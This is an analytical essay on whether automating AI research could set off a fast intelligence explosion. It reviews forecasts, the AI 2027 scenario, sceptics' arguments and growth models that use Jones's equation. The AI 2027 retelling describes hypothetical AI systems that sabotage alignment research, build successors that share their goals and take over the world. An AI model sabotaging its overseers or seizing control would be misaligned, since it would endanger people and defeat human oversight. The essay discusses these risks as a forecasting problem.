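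Chan and colleagues concede that four things work against the loop, the most familiar being diminishing returns. Fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development have needed many more researchers just to keep up the same rate of progress, because people find the easy ideas first. Researchers added all at once also duplicate one another's work, and some research is hard to divide. Chan and colleagues think the available estimates of r suggest that progress would still accelerate, but they describe the data as limited.

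They are less confident about compute and data. Researchers need computers to test ideas, and if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips could prevent a software-driven explosion. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own training material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeds. AI research shares some of this advantage, but biologists often have to wait for the results of an experiment.

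Even a few tasks that are hard to automate could limit the speedup. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would speed up by at most ten times. Theoretical work suggests that sufficiently fast automation could overcome this limit when AI improves both software and hardware, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will limit the speedup.

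A large training run can also last three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress. It matters a good deal for the 17-month timetable, which doesn't account for training time or for limits on compute and data. The third doubling of software efficiency is supposed to take about two and a half months, less than one such run. The timetable works only if companies can shorten the runs or keep improving a model after its main training. They already do some of both, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far either can go.

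They conclude only that a path to a software-driven intelligence explosion is coherent and fits the existing evidence. They say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed to start one, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. A tentative extrapolation of recent trends suggests that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

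### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the same loop as a story with dates, which co-author Eli Lifland retells in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research. In the story, AI makes software progress at the leading companies about one and a half times as fast by early 2026 as it would be with people alone. In early 2027, the systems of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, come close to automating all coding, and China steals its leading model. OpenBrain then takes about a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

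Meanwhile, people inside the company notice signs that the AI is misaligned and may be sabotaging alignment research. Someone resigns and leaks the warnings to *The New York Times*. The story splits into two endings when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the ending its writers considered more likely, the race continues. The AI systems build successors that share their goals, gain control of a rapidly growing robot economy, and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this happens to work. Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending that would hold up even if alignment took longer than those few months, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic.

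A year from automated coding to superintelligence is a fast takeoff by most people's standards, though far slower than Yudkowsky's hours or weeks. The one-year figure did not come from a calculation. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was about the middle of Kokotajlo's range of estimates. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved later by publication, but changing the date of the takeoff or halving its speed would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Their numerical forecasts helped them space the milestones, but they mostly used them to explain reasoning they already had.

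*AI 2027* is useful for showing what a continuous takeoff could look like from month to month. Describing such a takeoff doesn't make it more likely, and each added detail makes the complete story less likely. Lifland remembers giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI has in the scenario.

### How the dates have moved

In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication, while their median forecasts were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in one year and still put more than half of its probability on later years. News reports about the team's later revisions caused more confusion. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in several of them, including an article in *The Guardian* about a "leading AI expert"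 who had delayed his timeline.

Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that both men had moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. They were forecasting when an AI would be so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

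By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also corrected their mathematical model of takeoff, which had let AI benefit from new algorithms without waiting for a training run. Adding the wait made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model still left out other unavoidable delays in real research, so he set a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of his simulations.

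The largest revision came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers it would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

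The revision deserves some caution. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. The model underestimated the speed-up, which is bad news for anyone hoping for a slow takeoff, but a model that missed so badly is weak support for precise new dates. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The team's simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researchers anywhere from July 2027 to mid-2028.

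The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of the team's concern but thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such automated researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%, and points out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift its important dates a lot.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more about the explosion itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a software-driven explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil accepts that better AI will help make better AI, but he doubts there is enough evidence to expect this loop to continue through many factors of ten on a fixed stock of chips.

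## The case that AI progress will stay gradual

People who expect gradual progress reject different parts of the opposing view. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits that view into three predictions. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. A sceptic can accept the first prediction and reject the second, or accept both and think the third is wrong by decades.

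Researchers are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. Company researchers see systems that outsiders don't, but they have more reason to believe in what they are building. The sample is small and most of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the split is weak evidence about who is right.

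### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is usually an optimist about technology and foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries. But he has doubted a sudden AI takeoff for more than a decade, and none has happened so far. Hertling (2014) replied to two of Naam's posts, including *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*.

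Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but argues that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. As a simple illustration, suppose outside investment produces one unit of improvement. If the feedback has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, the better AI adds another 0.2 units, which lead to another 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If it has a tenth, the total is 1.11. Research goes faster than it would without AI, but it still needs a constant supply of money, chips and people.

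Part of his case is that coding tests overstate how much research AI can do alone. OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than those their coding scores suggested they could do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. This is a good reason not to treat a coding score as a measure of research ability, but it is less useful as a guide to the next few years, since OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

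Naam also argues that large increases in AI use have brought only small gains. By his account, token use per researcher at OpenAI had grown 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were steady, doubling the tokens would produce about 7% more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of their value, because better agents might help a company choose more informative ones. A company also can't run 124 times as many experiments if it doesn't have the chips. Still, the figures show that extra AI labour alone has not produced a matching amount of research.

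His third argument, about cost, is that longer training and longer thinking both bring steeply diminishing returns. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to *maintaining* its pace of progress. On this view, better AI partly serves to keep research from slowing down. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a similar conclusion from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that every unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. This is a serious problem for the explosion hypothesis but doesn't disprove it, because an automated workforce might grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

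His fourth argument is now out of date. In September Naam saw no sign of acceleration, but in November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The exact figures should be treated with caution. Smith notes that METR used Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that aren't public. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. But even Garicano and Imas, who are sceptics, accept that progress has accelerated.

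A sceptic can still reply that twice the speed isn't an explosion, because AI tools might provide one large gain and then leave research at a new, steady pace. Naam called his estimate of the loop's strength tentative and said it should change with the data. The November figures are a reason to revise it upwards, though they don't show that the loop can sustain itself.

### Would a million agents help?

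Chan and colleagues expect automated research to draw on a workforce of millions. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) replies that extra agents are useful mainly for speed. A large team can solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains often shrink quickly as the team grows, and they may stop. He finds that the gains from parallel work in experiments are far smaller than those assumed in models that predict an explosion.

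He doubted that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents got much better at dividing up the work. This already looks too pessimistic, at least in mathematics. Many people credit a team of 10,000 agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was describing AI's effect on mathematics as an avalanche.

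We can't tell from these successes how much the extra agents contributed, because the underlying models were also improving. A fair test would compare one agent with a thousand on the same hard problems, using the same model. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. His argument weakens the assumption that a million automated researchers would produce as much as a million human ones, but a workforce that size could be very inefficient and still outproduce a few thousand people.

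### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks a more ambitious claim. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is about the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For that to happen, growth has to keep accelerating for a long time. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that it would:

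- Such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- The slowest part of a process holds up the rest.
- Physical limits constrain the hardware.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it.

Chess illustrates the last of these. Programs have needed exponential growth in computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. If intelligence works the same way, a machine that keeps doubling its resources will improve by only the same modest amount with each doubling.

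But chess ratings are an awkward way to measure ability. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Whether the returns look poor depends on the unit, and intelligence has no natural unit. An intelligence explosion depends on how much better the machine becomes at AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

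Thorstad also criticises the arguments for an intelligence explosion. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a modest increase in intelligence can bring a large increase in the ability to design machines, as comparing Alan Turing with an ordinary person seems to show. Thorstad objects that a comparison between two humans can't establish that the pattern would continue through many generations of machines. Good's argument has the same gap, and nobody has closed it by reasoning alone.

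Thorstad's objections are strong against the version of the explosion hypothesis in which growth continues until machines are thousands of times as intelligent as people. They are weaker against a version in which research speeds up tenfold for a year or two and then runs into limits. Chan and colleagues' argument depends only on such a burst, and they already accept that bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually end it.

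The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Thorstad. She calls the prediction that AI will become smarter than us by 2030 baseless, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than people. Häggström replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that this argument would rule out predicting almost any invention, since a person who could describe one in full would already have invented it. His reply succeeds against the general argument. Engineers also never specified the operations a language model uses to prove a theorem; the ability emerged from training. But his reply doesn't settle whether AI will surpass people by 2030, and answering that requires evidence about AI.

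### Engineering versus ideas

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, makes a more practical objection in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). He accepts that AI is transforming research but expects friction and complexity to prevent a fast takeoff. In March 2026, he found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step. He was unsure which new tasks they would master that year beyond coding and operating computers through text commands, but the breakthroughs in mathematics came within months.

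By October he expected much more from AI as an engineer. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI across large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". If AI makes ideas much easier to carry out, good ideas become more valuable.

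Patel (2026) takes the opposite view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can check many of the results. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and an AI can try thousands of changes to improve the score.

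Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objected that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that there are many good measures, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and that real advances tend to improve several at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

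This is a good reply to the idea that AI can contribute only engineering. It doesn't show that a rising score will always lead to a more capable system, or that AI will abandon a measure once it stops being useful. Patel also concedes that current models are narrow. He says GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't be his video editor.

### Intelligence that belongs to a society

In a widely read 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the idea of one mind improving itself is mistaken. He thought intelligence was always adapted to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better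 brain by itself would not achieve much.

Chollet added that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces instruments and knowledge that help scientists do more science, but he saw only steady progress despite rapidly growing effort. In a long reply that year, Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that a mind doesn't need to be good at every conceivable problem because it only has to cope with the world we live in.

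Language models have weakened Chollet's argument in another way. AI systems at large laboratories are not isolated, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, can use existing software, and can run as many copies that exchange results. Chollet was right to doubt that an isolated genius could redesign itself without limit, but his argument applies much less to a company full of automated researchers, which would have its own culture and tools. The comparison with science is still relevant, though past science depended on human researchers, who could not copy themselves.

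In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas accept that an intelligence explosion may be coming but don't expect it to produce one enormous mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and institutions. The next would come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together, and would spread and specialise like a city.

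They see a small version of this inside today's models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a hard problem, their text often resembles a conversation in which different voices raise objections, check steps and settle disagreements. If good reasoning has this social structure, better organisation might improve AI as much as a larger model would. Naam's evidence on agent teams counts against this, because it suggests that adding more of today's agents helps little on hard problems. Evans and his co-authors could answer that nobody has yet found the right way to organise the agents.

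They often describe a different route to advanced AI more than they argue that progress will be slow. A city usually grows gradually, but a society of software agents could reorganise itself much faster than a human one. If they are right, keeping AI under control will require rules and checks for whole populations of agents, as well as ways to train each agent to behave.

### Fast research and slow social change

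The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on what happens after an AI system leaves the laboratory. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They also reject a fast takeoff and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

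They separate inventing new methods, developing products, and deciding to use those products. Each step has its own speed limit. A hospital can't safely rely on a system just because it did well on a test. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate to its makers, but outside researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. Organisations must also change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them.

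Some early figures on AI fit this pattern. In surveys Narayanan cites, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of early adoption than of current adoption.

George Hotz, who runs a company that makes driver-assistance devices, makes a similar argument about the physical world. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he lists wrong parts, components that fail after twenty minutes, and a three-week boat journey from China that no amount of machine intelligence will shorten. Making a chip takes three months. These delays are good reasons to doubt that superintelligent AI would rebuild the economy in weeks, but they do much less to prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips.

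The same distinction applies to most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI doesn't delay an AI company that uses its own system the day it finishes training. Slow adoption could still hold research back indirectly, by reducing revenue or giving AI less experience to learn from. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption limits innovation as well.

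Patel describes a study he funded that provides some evidence against that last point. It compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but the data improved mainly through filtering text and generating new examples, which AI researchers can do without help from doctors or lawyers. The study covered only the first stage of training, so it doesn't show that AI can learn a surgeon's or a manager's job without practice. It does suggest that AI research could keep speeding up while those professions changed slowly.

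Events since the essay have supported its social forecasts better than its doubts about capability. In September 2026 Narayanan noted that AI was writing nearly all of the code for many software teams. These teams released software moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users, but the predicted explosion of software did not happen and engineers did not become obsolete. He expects people to keep the parts of a job that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, even if AI performs every task that can be specified.

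He applies this to AI research as well. Handing over a task doesn't necessarily automate the whole process, and automating the process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Researchers who all use the same models even risk pursuing the same ideas. METR's estimate nevertheless suggests that progress has sped up in at least one company. It is less certain whether the speedup will last, since Narayanan thinks it may take years to tell real progress from mere productivity.

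Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argued that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many limits on its power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and access to the physical world, so better technical design can't remove them. They also pointed out that technical forecasts have fared better than social ones. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he conceded that those about its social effects were not.

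*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual but disputes that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies. This seems right. Electricity also spread slowly, but people had to do the research that improved it, whereas AI might do research on better AI. Outside limits on AI also protect people only as long as people can enforce them. A bank can require human approval for a transfer, but that rule is of little use against a system that can break into the bank's computers.

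Narayanan has more recently allowed for this possibility. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But in his September note, he warned that if AI research became a closed loop without people, the balance of control between humans and AI could break. He considers regulating that loop more important and more practical than regulating how much computing power a company uses.

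## Do returns to AI research rise or fall?

Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that AI can speed up AI research, but they disagree about whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. The answer depends on whether the automated workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. A company has one AI system that does all its research and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the company can run two such systems on the same hardware.

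Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two systems finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four systems finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and if that held for every later doubling, infinitely many would fit into the first eight months.

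Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many. Ideas get harder to find in both cases.

### The standard equation

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth:

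dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for the efficiency of software, so A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much of the same work.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.
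- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, then once A has doubled, the same researchers improve it at only 76% of the original percentage rate.

With a constant number of researchers and a β above 0, growth therefore fades. Jones argued that technology had still kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially too. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population had grown faster as it became larger. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology helped to feed more people.

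AI could make this loop much tighter, because better software would enlarge the research workforce without anyone having to raise children. Suppose that AI does all of the research, and let C be the amount of compute that runs the automated researchers. Twice as much compute can run twice as many of them, and so can software that is twice as efficient. In suitable units, then, L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

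dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

To find the percentage growth rate, divide both sides by A. If compute stays fixed, δ C^λ is a constant, and

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential.

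Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, while Forethought, like Chan and colleagues, uses it for the returns to research effort, which in this equation is λ/β. Both values pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. Here r always means λ/β.

If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. For example, if r is 1.5 and research effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency will eventually grow by about 15% a year. Economists can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using data from the period when people did the research.

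### How much difference the exponents make

Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, compute stays fixed, and software efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table shows how efficiency would then change under three illustrative sets of exponents.

| Years after full automation | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (r = 0.67) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
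| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 220 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

In the last column, the growth rate reaches ten times its original value after about 4.1 years. By then, efficiency is 100,000 times its original level and tripling about every five weeks. The equation reaches a singularity less than six months later. If the two exponents are swapped, the growth rate falls to about half its original value over the same period, and efficiency rises only about 25-fold.

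After one year, however, the three columns are close together. An observer would have to distinguish 2.7-fold growth from 3.5-fold growth, and published estimates of how quickly AI software improves differ by more than that. The fast version would be well under way by the time the difference was obvious.

A fizzle can still be fast. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about thirty times as efficient in ten months. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of today's progress from better software and more hardware combined. But it would happen when AI could already do all AI research, so people could have little time to prepare.

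### What the historical data show

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found that fields such as farming and computer hardware need ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. In Jones's equation, this means β is above 0.

An explosion could still happen, depending on whether β is greater than λ. In computer hardware, for example, Forethought estimates that each doubling of total past spending on research historically halved the cost of computing power about seven times, which means r was about 7. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, r was about 5. Forethought thinks these numbers may be somewhat too high, and they count spending on equipment as well as on researchers, so r for labour alone would be lower. Even so, r can be well above 1 in a field where ideas are getting harder to find. Hardware progress didn't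 explode, because people did the research and better chips didn't produce more researchers.

The most direct estimates for AI software come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and progress by earlier estimates of how quickly the computation needed to train a system of a given ability had fallen. By this measure of progress, software quality has tripled if a system that matches last year's best needs a third as much computation to train.

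Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r in the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9. Taken alone, these favour an explosion, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

The measurements behind these intervals are weak too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the research effort behind a field's progress. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over parts of a neural network. Much of the inspiration for them came from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work.

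Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Efficiency therefore grew slightly more slowly than research effort, which gives an r just below 1. This method leaves out the ideas that outsiders published, which also helped OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort grew more slowly outside the companies, in which case including it would raise the estimate.

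Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also get an r of about 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because Whitfill worked on both papers and they rely on similar figures. Other published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list would give different values of r. One study estimates that training efficiency for the largest models improves about 2.5-fold a year, while another estimates a tenfold yearly improvement from all software methods together. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.8 using the first estimate and about 2.1 using the second.

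Forethought collected estimates of r for several other kinds of software. Epoch AI's central estimates included 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. A rough estimate for algorithms in general, based on the number of programmers and computer science graduates, was about 4. These fields are less relevant to today's AI, but the estimates show that r varies a lot between kinds of software.

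Forethought then adjusted the figures for AI. It first raised them because most of the data leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and because new abilities matter as well as efficiency. It thought each of these might double r, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical improvements came while compute was growing quickly and some of them may have depended on that growth. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and whether a reader expects an explosion can depend on which ones they accept.

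The evidence makes an r above 1 quite plausible without making an r below 1 unlikely. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they recommend experiments that directly control the data, compute or algorithms.

An r above 1 would also have to last. Eventually r must fall to 0, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, and more research wouldn't help at that limit. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above human ability. Cunningham and colleagues add that some parts of AI software may reach their own limits much sooner. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

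The threshold of 1 also applies only once AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, an improvement in AI adds less to the total research effort, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that the loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

### From an estimate of r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues based their timetable, in which progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, on these estimates. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central figures for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an r of about 1.39.

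That is lower than the r of 1.5 in the last column of the table above, where the same speed-up took 4.1 years. Chan and colleagues start from faster growth, with efficiency doubling every four and a half months instead of tripling in a year. Their exponents are also further apart. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15% in the table, where the difference is 0.2, and by 31% in Chan and colleagues' calculation, where it is 0.39.

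The λ of 1.40 is a weakness in the timetable. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than two and a half times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work and each made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the timetable also depends on the difference between λ and β.

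If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the highest value that Jones's reasoning allows, the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.7, it gives about 32 months. The speed-up still arrives in under three years, so correcting λ does not by itself make the takeoff gradual. An r below 1 would have a much larger effect, because there would be no acceleration.

The timetable also assumes that r stays constant through about nine doublings of efficiency and that better software increases the effective number of researchers in proportion. Chan and colleagues say both assumptions are uncertain.

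Jones's equation may also be inaccurate at such speeds. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times within a year or two. The equation puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill, like Chan and colleagues, reject that result. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation that limits how much a sudden increase in research effort can achieve, but it is harder to estimate from data.

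### Why progress would not become infinite

In Jones's equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, research goes in rounds, because a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help find the next improvement. Ord's August 2026 paper shows how the mathematics changes when the model includes these rounds.

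Ord proves that progress reaches a singularity if and only if two conditions hold. The time per generation must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. A finite number of generations, each adding a finite amount, can only produce a finite total. But if infinitely many generations fit into the period and their combined gains have no limit, progress passes every finite level before the period ends.

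Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. Halving it each round is enough. But if the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time is infinite, even though the generation time approaches zero.

Whether ability reaches infinity in a finite time depends much more on how quickly the rounds of research shorten than on how much each round adds. Suppose that each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level of ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in fifteen months, but it is still finite on every future date. If each round instead adds only 1 but takes half as long as the round before, ability grows past every limit within twice the length of the first round.

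Ord illustrates the role of generation time with an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Computers have been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose that AI takes over the research behind these doublings, and that the first one takes two years. The automated researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and at the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite.

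Real chips would not improve this way, because each new generation also needs factories, money and more research. Even if everything else in the example worked, a minimum generation time alone would prevent the singularity. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months. Every doubling after that takes three months, so computers become sixteen times as fast each year, indefinitely or until they reach some other limit.

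Growth of sixteenfold a year is still an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, even though it never reaches infinity. The four doublings in that year would have taken eight years before automation. Ord makes a similar point about an even simpler case. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would produce a decade of progress.

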